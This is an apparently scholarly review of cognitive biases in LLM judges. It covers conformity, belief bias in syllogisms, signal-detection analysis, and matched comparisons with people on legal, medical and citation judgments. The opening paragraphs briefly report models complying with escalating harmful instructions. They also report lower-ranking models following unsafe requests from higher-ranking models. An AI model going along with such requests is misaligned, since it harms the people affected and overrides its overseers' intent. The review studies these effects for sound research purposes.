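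The model versions still test compliance with a series of increasingly harmful instructions. This compliance matters for a model that can send messages or buy things, because it could carry out a harmful instruction even if it took the situation for fiction. But compliance alone doesn't establish an authority effect, since a model might continue for anyone who asked. Researchers would need to attribute the same orders to someone without authority and see whether the model stopped sooner.

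Experiments on rank come closer to that comparison. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which researchers cast models as principals and teachers, or managers and employees, and had them talk to each other. The lower-ranking models were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests from higher-ranking ones. Shafaqna's *AI chatbots mirror human power biases, study finds*, apparently about the same study, adds that larger proprietary models could partly suppress the effect when told to, while smaller and open-source models mostly could not. A model told to play an employee may defer because employees in its training text do, so its deference may be accurate role-play as well as a safety problem.

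### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

In people, a gap between private belief and public statement is a typical sign of normative influence. Models sometimes reason their way to one answer and then choose another, which looks like the same gap. Weng and colleagues give an example from Llama 3 70B and interpret it as the model adopting the majority's opinion despite knowing better. However, the example comes from the Doubt protocol, where the peers' final answer was right, and the model departed from both that answer and its own reasoning.

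A clearer case would be a judge that writes "A is correct" and then picks B, as its six peers did. Even this would not prove that the judge wants to fit in. The written reasoning is part of the same output as the choice, so it isn't a private opinion hidden from the group. The prompt contains B six times, and repetition alone can make a language model more likely to write B. The judge may also recognise Asch's experiment, especially if the prompt names it, and give the answer that participants are known for.

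A model's stated reasons may not show how much its peers influenced it. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 cases that the researchers had classed as conformity. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260. Both had changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers, so the difference may reflect how the models describe influence rather than how much it affected them.

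To show normative influence, an experiment would have to vary the social pressure on a model while keeping the evidence the same. A researcher could show a model the same six answers twice, saying once that the peers will read its reply and decide whether it stays in the group, and once that only the researcher will read it. If the model agreed with the peers more often in the first case, their expectations or power would be the cause, since the evidence didn't change. Neither BenchForm nor Germani and Spitale's experiment made this comparison, so neither can establish normative influence. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether the model wanted approval or had learned from human writing that people conform when others are watching.

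To test separately for informational influence, a researcher would tell the model in one version that the six peers worked independently, and in the other that five of them copied the first. A model that uses the answers as evidence should shift toward the peers' answer much less in the second version. If it shifts just as far, it is giving five copies the weight of five independent opinions.

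## Belief bias: judging an argument by its conclusion

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. A judge with this bias tends to accept invalid arguments for familiar truths and reject valid arguments for surprising claims. Opinions can influence an LLM judge even when the prompt doesn't include them, because the model has learned much of what people believe from its training text.

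### Validity, soundness and believability

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises really are true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion. A conclusion is believable if it fits what people already think about the world. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

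| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The whale argument is valid but unsound, because some mammals don't walk. Every statement in the rose argument is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would show that cows are flowers because they need water. A judge assessing validity should accept both valid arguments and reject both invalid ones, whether or not the conclusions are believable.

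### What the students accepted

Evans and colleagues used premises that supported one conclusion but not its reverse. For example, "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. They don't imply the reverse, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although almost everyone believes it. Swapping "addictive things" and "cigarettes" in the premises changes which conclusion follows. Most students read the premises in a passage of about 80 words that resembled a news article, and had to say whether the conclusion followed if the passage was true.

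These are the percentages of conclusions the students accepted:

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Three indices summarise each row. The logic effect is the average acceptance of valid arguments minus that of invalid ones. The belief effect is the average acceptance of believable conclusions minus that of unbelievable ones. The interaction is the effect of validity on unbelievable conclusions minus its effect on believable ones. For Experiment 2, they are:

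$$\text{logic} = \frac{86 + 62}{2} - \frac{66 + 13}{2} = 34.5$$

$$\text{belief} = \frac{86 + 66}{2} - \frac{62 + 13}{2} = 38.5$$

$$\text{interaction} = (62 - 13) - (86 - 66) = 29$$

The students therefore responded to both logic and belief, and validity mattered much more when they did not believe the conclusion. In Experiment 1, the belief effect was 65 points, and validity made no difference to how often students accepted believable conclusions. For Experiment 3, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage. The belief effect was still 49.5 points, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain it. The interaction between validity and belief was 23 points, just short of statistical significance.

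### Worse reasoning, or a lower bar for "valid"

One explanation of the interaction is that people check the logic only when they find the conclusion unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Another explanation, misinterpreted necessity, is that people have trouble with conclusions that the premises allow but don't require, so they judge those conclusions by whether they believe them.

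Evans and colleagues had some students think aloud, and the recordings are evidence against selective scrutiny. Some students mentioned the premises before the conclusion, which suggests that they checked the logic. Yet these students still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected 30% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones. The materials may also have contributed to the difference, because people had rated the believable conclusions as very believable but the unbelievable ones as only mildly unbelievable.

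Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that belief doesn't change how well people reason, only how readily they say "valid". Their argument uses signal detection theory, which assumes that each argument gives a person some impression of its strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the person says "valid" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how far apart the two kinds are on average. If *H* is the share of valid arguments a person accepts and *F* the share of invalid ones, then

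$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.86) is 1.08. A lower *c* means a greater readiness to say "valid". Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give acceptance rates from one of the 2010 experiments:

| Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Difference | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
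|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 1.08 − 0.28 = 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94 | 0 |

On the signal-detection measure, people's sensitivity is similar for believable and unbelievable conclusions, but their criterion differs greatly. Subtracting the percentages instead suggests that people reason noticeably better about unbelievable conclusions.

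The same formula gives a different result for Experiment 2 by Evans and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. This looks like a real difference in reasoning, but the formula assumes that impressions of strength vary equally for valid and invalid arguments. If they varied about twice as much for valid ones, a single level of sensitivity could produce all four percentages. Two pairs of rates are too few to show which explanation is right, so Dube and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. Each level of confidence works like a separate criterion, which gives many pairs of rates. Dube and colleagues concluded from the resulting curves that only the criterion had moved.

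Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) reach the same conclusion in *Belief bias is response bias*, using a different signal-detection model. But Rotello and Heit mention work by Trippas and colleagues in which belief also affected accuracy under some conditions, such as when people of higher ability had unlimited time for complex syllogisms.

The dispute affects whether people who use an LLM judge can correct for belief bias by adjusting the pass mark. If belief shifts only the judge's criterion, they could compensate by setting a higher pass mark for arguments with believable conclusions. But adjusting the pass mark can't recover the information about validity that the judge loses if belief reduces its sensitivity.

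Rotello and Heit also show that a common measure of belief bias can't resolve this question. Many studies subtract accuracy on problems where logic and belief conflict from accuracy on problems where they agree. When the four cells contain equal numbers of problems, this gap always equals the belief effect, so it measures how far belief shifts acceptance but not whether belief impairs reasoning. In the table above, accuracy is 77% where logic and belief agree and 53.5% where they conflict, while people accepted 73.5% of believable conclusions and 50% of unbelievable ones. Both differences are 23.5 points.

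### From early models to newer ones

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new syllogisms that the models were less likely to have seen, and gave them to people and to five models that are now old. All five models answered more accurately when logic and belief agreed. GPT-3.5 and two large versions of Google's PaLM 2 also showed the interaction between logic and belief found in people. Chinchilla and a smaller PaLM 2 didn't, and their answers depended more on content than on validity. When the researchers replaced the nouns with nonsense words, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla still had a strong tendency to answer "valid" regardless of the logic, so belief was not the only thing distorting their answers.

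Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten newer models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families on 384 syllogisms. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. Their "content effect" is the same quantity as the belief effect above. This table gives the percentage of correct answers in each cell for half of the models, with the students from Experiment 2 for comparison:

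| Who answered | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (1983) | 86 | 62 | 34 | 87 | +38.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, direct | 100 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | +41.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 96.0 | 71.3 | 93.3 | 98.0 | +14.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, direct | 100 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | +34.8 points |
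| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 100 | +9.5 points |
| Qwen3 14B, direct | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | +21.3 points |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 98.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 100 | +1.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B, direct | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | +6.3 points |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 98.7 | 87.4 | 97.5 | 99.0 | +6.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, direct | 100 | 83.9 | 76.7 | 86.3 | +12.9 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, reasoning | 98.7 | 100 | 90.0 | 90.1 | −0.6 points |

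All ten models showed a belief effect when they answered directly, and reasoning reduced it in all but Qwen3 32B. With reasoning, that model's accuracy rose in three cells but fell slightly on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Qwen2.5 7B and the students had similar belief effects, but the students usually accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions, while Qwen2.5 7B usually rejected good arguments for unbelievable ones. When answering directly, nine of the ten models showed an interaction in the opposite direction from that in humans, and Qwen3 32B showed none.

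The materials may explain part of that reversal. A syllogism's two premises can combine in 64 ways, and only 27 of these support any conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues paired those 27 with valid conclusions and the other 37 with invalid ones. A model could therefore get every answer right from the premises alone, using rules such as "two negative premises never support a conclusion." The students couldn't do this, because Evans and colleagues used the same kind of premises for valid and invalid arguments.

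Some larger models showed almost no belief bias. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 100% of the time where logic and belief agreed and 98.6% of the time where they conflicted. Its only mistakes were rejecting about 2% of the valid arguments with unbelievable or nonsense conclusions. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 99.7% and 91.8%, and rejected about 11% of those arguments. Telling the models to think step by step helped little, perhaps because the prompt also required a one-word answer.

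### When a general lean looks like belief bias

The weaker models in the same experiment appear to have an enormous belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B was right on 82.0% of the syllogisms where logic and belief agreed and 35.2% where they conflicted, a gap of 46.9 points. But this gap equals the belief effect only when the four cells are the same size, and here they were very unequal. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, so their totals imply these numbers:

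| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Logic and belief "agree" on 82 of these syllogisms, and 64 of them are invalid with unbelievable or nonsense conclusions. A judge that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, which would look like a belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Even if it had accepted believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often, its low acceptance rate would have produced a gap of about 43 points.

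The unequal cells can also hide a bias. Gemma 3 27B probably had a belief bias in the human direction, even though it scored −13.7 points, which looks like a reversed bias. It accepted most arguments, and that tendency alone would have given it a score of about −25 points.

A test with only one kind of argument has a similar weakness. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese benchmark, concentrates on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. A model that called everything valid would do very well on it.

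SemEval, a yearly competition for language-processing systems, avoided this problem in 2026. Its task on validity and content used 960 syllogisms balanced across the four cells (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026) and covered 12 languages (*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lists both the first and the ninth team on the basic validity task with 100% accuracy and no content effect. But these scores are for whole systems. The ITLC team relied on deterministic parsing, in which a fixed program analyses the argument's form, so its perfect score doesn't show that a language model alone would ignore the conclusion.

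The ranking also depended heavily on where a system made its mistakes. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula for the final score, where *Acc* is accuracy and *CE* the content effect:

$$\text{score} = \frac{Acc}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

One team had 99.48% accuracy and a content effect of 1.06, and scored 57.68. Another was less accurate (97.91%) but had a content effect of 0.02, and scored 95.81. These figures would fit one and four mistakes, respectively, in a test of 191 syllogisms. A single mistake creates a content effect because it falls in only one cell, but four mistakes can cancel out if each falls in a different cell. The measure also counts differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a system that called everything valid would get a large "content effect" even if it ignored content.

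### Truth and validity inside the models

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the belief effect in the models' activations. They computed a direction for validity by averaging the activations that preceded the answer "valid" and subtracting the average for "invalid". They computed a direction for truth in the same way, by asking the models whether single statements were true or false. In Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, the two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two unrelated tasks had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

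The researchers then tested for a causal link by changing the activations. In nine of the ten models, moving them along the truth direction at the best layer reversed more than three-quarters of the verdicts on validity. This is good evidence that judgments of truth and validity share some processing, but weaker evidence that the models confuse the two concepts. "Valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers, so the shared direction could partly be a general readiness to affirm. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the belief effect without significantly changing the similarity between the directions, so that similarity can't be the whole cause of the effect.

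Bertolazzi and colleagues also pushed the activations away from those typical of the truth task and toward those typical of the validity task. In Qwen2.5 32B, this cut the belief effect from 34.8 points to 7.2 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, though they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable.

### A four-cell test for a grader

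A model that labels syllogisms as valid or invalid is judging arguments, but a student's essay or proof is much longer and usually receives a mark instead of a label. To measure belief bias in grading, researchers would need equal numbers of submissions, similar in length and style, for each of the four combinations of valid or invalid reasoning with a believable or unbelievable conclusion.

If the assignment is to prove a known theorem, every submission ends with the same true conclusion, so the test fills only the two cells with believable conclusions. Researchers could fill the other two by using artificial premises. For example, "Assume that every even number is prime; therefore 8 is prime" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. To check believability, researchers should also ask the judge in a separate request whether each conclusion is true, since a result that surprises students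 may be familiar to a model.

A third version of each argument, with nonsense words, would show whether belief raises the marks for believable conclusions or lowers the marks for unbelievable ones. The marks would also help with the question that Dube and colleagues raised, because they can separate sensitivity from the criterion without confidence ratings. If a judge gives marks from 0 to 5, researchers can count how many valid and invalid arguments get at least 1, at least 2, and so on, and each cut-off gives another pair of acceptance rates.

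Checking a judge's accuracy on ordinary submissions could miss belief bias. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when logic and belief agree and 60% of the time when they conflict. On a test split evenly between the two kinds of cases, its accuracy is 77.5%. If logic and belief agree in 90% of ordinary submissions, its accuracy there is 91.5%. But it would still get 40% of the conflicting cases wrong, which include well-argued answers that reach an unexpected conclusion.

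### When a true conclusion should count

The criterion in many rubrics is a "good argument" rather than a valid one, and a good argument arguably needs true premises. Under that rubric, a judge is right to mark down the argument that whales walk, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. Rejecting it is an error only if the task is to assess validity. The argument that roses are flowers should get a low mark under either rubric, since its conclusion doesn't follow. Invalid arguments with true conclusions are therefore the better test of belief bias when the criterion is a good argument.

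Believability can even be legitimate evidence about validity. Suppose a student always starts from true premises, half of the student's arguments are valid, and the invalid ones reach a true conclusion 60% of the time by luck. If the conclusion is true, the chance that the argument is valid is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 62.5\%$$

An argument with a false conclusion can't be both valid and based on true premises, so a judge that couldn't follow the reasoning would be right to use the conclusion as a clue. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models learn to do this because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. But the clue doesn't help in a balanced four-cell test, where believable and unbelievable conclusions are equally likely to follow from the premises. Using it also violates instructions to assume the premises and assess only what follows from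 them.

A rubric can avoid the ambiguity by asking for two marks, one for whether the conclusion follows and one for whether the premises and conclusion are true. The judge's beliefs should affect only the second mark, so any effect on the first is a bias.

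## People and model judges given the same material

Qwen2.5 7B had a belief effect similar in size to that of Evans and colleagues' students, but the model and the students judged different arguments, so the similarity doesn't show that the model is as biased as a person. Testing that requires people and models to judge the same material.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both groups should get identical items, the same instructions and the same way of answering. A person who must choose between "positive" and "negative" isn't doing quite the same task as a model that may also answer "neutral". Both groups also need a control condition, because the comparison is between two shifts. If *T* and *C* are the average marks under treatment and control, the quantity to test is

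$$\text{difference} = (T_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{model}}) - (T_{\text{people}} - C_{\text{people}})$$

Showing that a model is more biased than people requires testing the difference between their shifts. It isn't enough to test each shift separately and find that only the model's is statistically significant. Suppose a famous school's name raises a model's marks by 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.10, and people's marks by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.12. The model's shift is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant by the usual convention, while the people's is 1.7, which isn't. But the two shifts differ by only 0.05, with a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.12²), or about 0.16, so these data give almost no reason to think the model is more biased.

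If people and model judges marked the same essays, researchers can calculate the difference between the two groups for each essay and treat the essays, not the repeated answers, as the independent units.

### A smaller shift with a larger effect size

Researchers often divide a shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, to compare results from different scales. The result is an effect size called *d*. Suppose people's marks shift by 0.4 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, and a model's shift by 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.2:

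$$d_{\text{people}} = \frac{0.4}{1.0} = 0.4 \qquad d_{\text{model}} = \frac{0.3}{0.2} = 1.5$$

The model's marks moved less, yet its effect size is almost four times as large. The two standard deviations measure different things. People's marks vary mainly because some people are stricter than others. A model's marks for the same essay vary because it picks its words partly at random, and the researcher controls how random the choice is. Reducing this randomness would increase *d* without making the judge more biased.

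A narrow spread does matter when an essay's average mark is close to the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 4, the marks for one essay follow a bell curve centred on 4.1, and the treatment lowers them by the amounts above. The essay's chance of passing falls from 69% to 16% when the model marks it, and from 54% to 38% when a person does. If the essay's average were 4.8 instead, the model would still pass it 99% of the time after the treatment, while its chance with a person would fall from 79% to 66%. The shift in points and the change in decisions are therefore more informative than *d*.

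### Guilt ratings from people and two GPT models

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a matched comparison. Its human data come from an earlier experiment in Poland, in which 120 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training made 715 final judgments about six simplified criminal cases. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and participants read them in one order or the other before rating the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The order should not have mattered, because the evidence was the same either way.

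Bessis and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the same cases, 720 times each. These are the average ratings, with the *F* statistic for the effect of order. A larger *F* means stronger evidence that order affects the ratings.

| Who judged | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Shift | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 5.6 | +1.3 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 5.4 | +1.5 | 425 |
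| GPT-5.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 | 71 |

GPT-5.2's ratings shifted only about a third as far as people's, but its *F* is larger because it gave nearly the same rating each time it saw a case. The published statistics imply a standard deviation within a case of about 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 2.5 for people. Which of them looks more biased depends on the standard deviation used to calculate *d*. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation within a case gives a *d* of about 0.6 for GPT-5.2 and 0.5 for people, while dividing by the standard deviation of ratings across all six cases gives 0.2 and 0.4.

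Bessis and colleagues tested the difference between the shifts and found that the effect of order varied among the three groups (*p* < 0.001). Their test doesn't show which groups differed, but the published statistics give a rough indication. The shift differed by 0.9 points between people and GPT-5.2 and by 0.2 points between people and GPT-4o, and I estimate a standard error of about 0.2 for each difference. So GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to order than people were, and GPT-4o was about as sensitive. With only six cases, neither result is sure to hold for other cases.

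The experiment also varied whether the judge had to give a first rating halfway through, before reading the second part. This is how the extra rating changed the final one:

| Who judged | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.04 | +0.33 |

In people, the extra rating strengthened the effect of whatever they read last. In GPT-4o, it raised the final ratings in both orders, which Bessis and colleagues call a "measurement bias" and treat as a different kind of effect. The figures suggest that GPT-4o had both effects. The extra rating raised its final ratings by about 1.0 on average and widened the gap between the two orders by 0.6, compared with 0.9 in people. That difference in widening was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.35), so the clear difference between GPT-4o and people was the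 general rise in ratings.

The conditions were not identical for people and models. People read the cases in Polish, and the models read English translations. Only the models got an instruction that began by calling them a helpful assistant. Each person also judged about six cases and could compare them, while the models judged each case without seeing the others.

### Doctors and federal judges

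Other studies compare new answers from models with older answers from people. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases using short clinical cases. They told the models to answer as various imaginary clinicians, each of whom saw two versions of every case. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that there were 500 of these clinicians.

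GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival statistics and 12% when it gave mortality statistics. Petrova reports that this gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of physicians. The model also rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate 85% of the time if the patient later died, but never if the patient recovered. GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case's opening sentence mentioned coughing up blood, but did so 26% of the time when it mentioned chronic lung disease instead.

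GPT-4 did better than doctors usually do on one of the ten, interpreting a positive screening test. It corrected for false positives 94% of the time in one version and 93% in the other. Gemini showed no framing effect in the surgery case. When tested for giving in to pressure, it was less likely to order a scan or test if someone had requested it.

The difference between 63 and 34 points is large, but the physicians answered a similar scenario in another study, not the same one under the same instructions. The 500 imaginary clinicians were little more than repeated samples from one model, since their specialty, experience and other traits had little effect on the answers. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also several generations old, and their figures may not apply to newer models, given the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the legal cases.

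Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment first run on 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal did not. Legally irrelevant factors swayed the human judges more easily, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

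With 31 judges, only about 15 would have seen each portrayal, so the difference between the two groups' verdicts could have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. The standard for a good decision is also disputed. According to the Law School's article, the result may show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. If a good judge should give some weight to the defendant's circumstances, GPT-4o's failure to do so is a fault.

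### Fake references and real ones

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) offers a closer parallel to grading. Chen and colleagues added errors, gendered content, fake references or formatting to answers, then checked whether the verdicts of human and model judges changed. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), fake references and rich formatting swayed both groups. This is good evidence that neither kind of judge is immune, but knowing that both were swayed doesn't establish which was swayed more, and the models Chen and colleagues tested are now old.

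Later researchers have mostly tested models without repeating the comparison with people. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built CALM, an automated test of 12 biases. For authority bias, GPT-4 invents a book citation and inserts it into one of two answers. In their example, both answers calculate the same product of two vectors, and the citation is added to the worse one. The judge should still prefer the better answer. Ye and colleagues left out human raters because they cost money and add subjective judgments of their own. That makes sense for testing many models, but it removes the human baseline. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* applied CALM to seven newer LLM judges, again without people.

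Recent studies still find bias in model judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including authority, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest of eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the stronger MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. Any comparison between people and LLM judges therefore depends heavily on which model the researchers chose.

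Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, do include people. They studied 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, for which 102 researchers had chosen the better answer, and asked four models to judge the same pairs in both orders. They then estimated how features of the citations related to each judge's choices, after allowing for the length and content of the answers. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for each increase of one standard deviation in its lead over the other answer:

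| Judge | More varied sources | More citations in total |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did. Gemma and Qwen also strongly preferred longer answers, while the researchers had a slight, non-significant preference for shorter ones. In a second set of 169 pairs, annotators who had or were studying for PhDs also preferred more varied sources, but fewer citations.

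These preferences aren't clearly biases. The models were instructed to assess the "appropriate use of citations", so citations were relevant to their judgments. Hou and colleagues also used the citations already in the answers instead of adding or removing any, so an answer with more varied sources may be better in ways their controls miss. Only the people could open the sources, and a researcher who marks down a long string of citations may have found that some don't support the text. Hou and colleagues also estimated the human and model effects separately, without testing the differences between them.

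### Product reviews with a second clause

*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) used ordinary writing instead of invented scenarios. Its dataset, WildFrame, contains 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. GPT-4 extended each one with a clause of the opposite sentiment, such as a complaint about the price after praise for the product. Eleven models and five crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then judged whether each extended statement was positive or negative overall.

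The models tended to change their verdicts on the same statements as people did. The correlation with the human votes, where 1 would be a perfect match, was lowest for GPT-3.5, at 0.52. It was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. People and all the models except GPT-4o changed more verdicts from negative to positive than the reverse.

A correlation measures whether two judges respond to the same items, but not whether they respond equally strongly. If a model were half as likely as people to change its verdict on each statement, its correlation with them would still be perfect. The human figures are also noisy because each comes from five votes, so even a model that matched public opinion exactly would score below 1. And the models could answer "neutral", an option the crowdworkers didn't have.

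The added clause changes the information, so WildFrame compares how people and models weigh mixed evidence, with no rule for which is right. When all five people agreed with each other but not with GPT-5-mini, the disagreements followed a pattern. People still judged "I love it! But it's too expensive" as positive, while the model called it negative. People often judged a statement about severe suffering as positive when a hopeful clause about growth followed it, while the model still judged it as negative.

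### Four patterns

The comparisons fall into four patterns:

| Pattern | What changed | People's shift | Model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both alike | Order of evidence | +1.3 points on a 10-point scale | GPT-4o: +1.5 |
| Model more | Survival or mortality statistics | 34 percentage points | GPT-4: 63 |
| Model less | Order of evidence | +1.3 points on a 10-point scale | GPT-5.2: +0.4 |
| Opposite directions | Extra rating, exonerating evidence last | −0.5 points on a 10-point scale | GPT-4o: +0.7 |

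The omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found also belongs under "model more". GPT-4o fits two patterns when compared with the same people on the same six cases, so a general claim that it is more or less biased than people would be meaningless. Averaging across biases would make the problem worse, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,100 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot. They then had models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 simulate these people's choices, using their demographic details and conversations. The models reproduced the human biases closely. But an unbiased judge with a good knowledge of psychology could also predict biased choices, so the result doesn't show that the models would make the same choices in their own grading.

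### Which people to compare with

The right human comparison group depends on whom the model would replace. If a company pays crowdworkers to rate its chatbot's answers, the crowdworkers' bias is the relevant baseline, even if experts would do better. A hospital considering a model's advice on surgery should compare it with surgeons' advice. A sample that represents the public suits a question about public opinion but provides little evidence about trained examiners.

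Some crowdworkers may use language models to do the work, which would make people and models look alike. Lior and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that their crowdworkers disagreed with each other more than the models did, as one would expect of people. They also had eight graduate students label 160 statements without access to language models. The students agreed slightly more with the models than with other people, by about 2 percentage points, so agreement with models is a poor sign that a crowdworker used one.

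Expert judgment can be biased too. In Mussweiler and colleagues' account of anchoring, an irrelevant sentencing demand influenced trial judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, using the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. But the benchmark includes any bias the judges share, so a model with the same bias could match it perfectly.

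The average shift may not match any individual participant's shift. If half the participants shift by 0.8 points and the other half don't shift at all, the average is 0.4. A model that shifts by 0.3 is then less biased than the average but more biased than half the people. To detect such differences, researchers would have to give each person many items in both versions and report what share of people shifted less than the model did.

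## Whether instruction tuning strengthens the biases

Developers tune nearly every LLM judge to follow instructions. Changing the tuning data might remove biases that the tuning produces, but it may do little about biases the base model already has.

"Tuning strengthens bias" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that tuned models show larger biases than base models, which researchers can check by testing both. A stronger claim is that tuning causes the difference, and testing it requires two versions of one model that differ only in tuning. The strongest is that the bias originates in tuning, so the base model had no disposition toward it. Tuning could also expose a bias without creating it. Suppose a base model has absorbed a preference for sure gains from human writing, but the preference never shows because the model rarely answers questions. It would appear once tuning taught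 the model to answer. Cheung and colleagues suggested that chatbot tuning caused their models' biases on moral dilemmas, which leaves open whether it created those biases or exposed them.

### Base and tuned models on three biases

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) began this line of research in *Instructed to Bias* by testing base and instruction-tuned models for belief bias and two decision-making biases.

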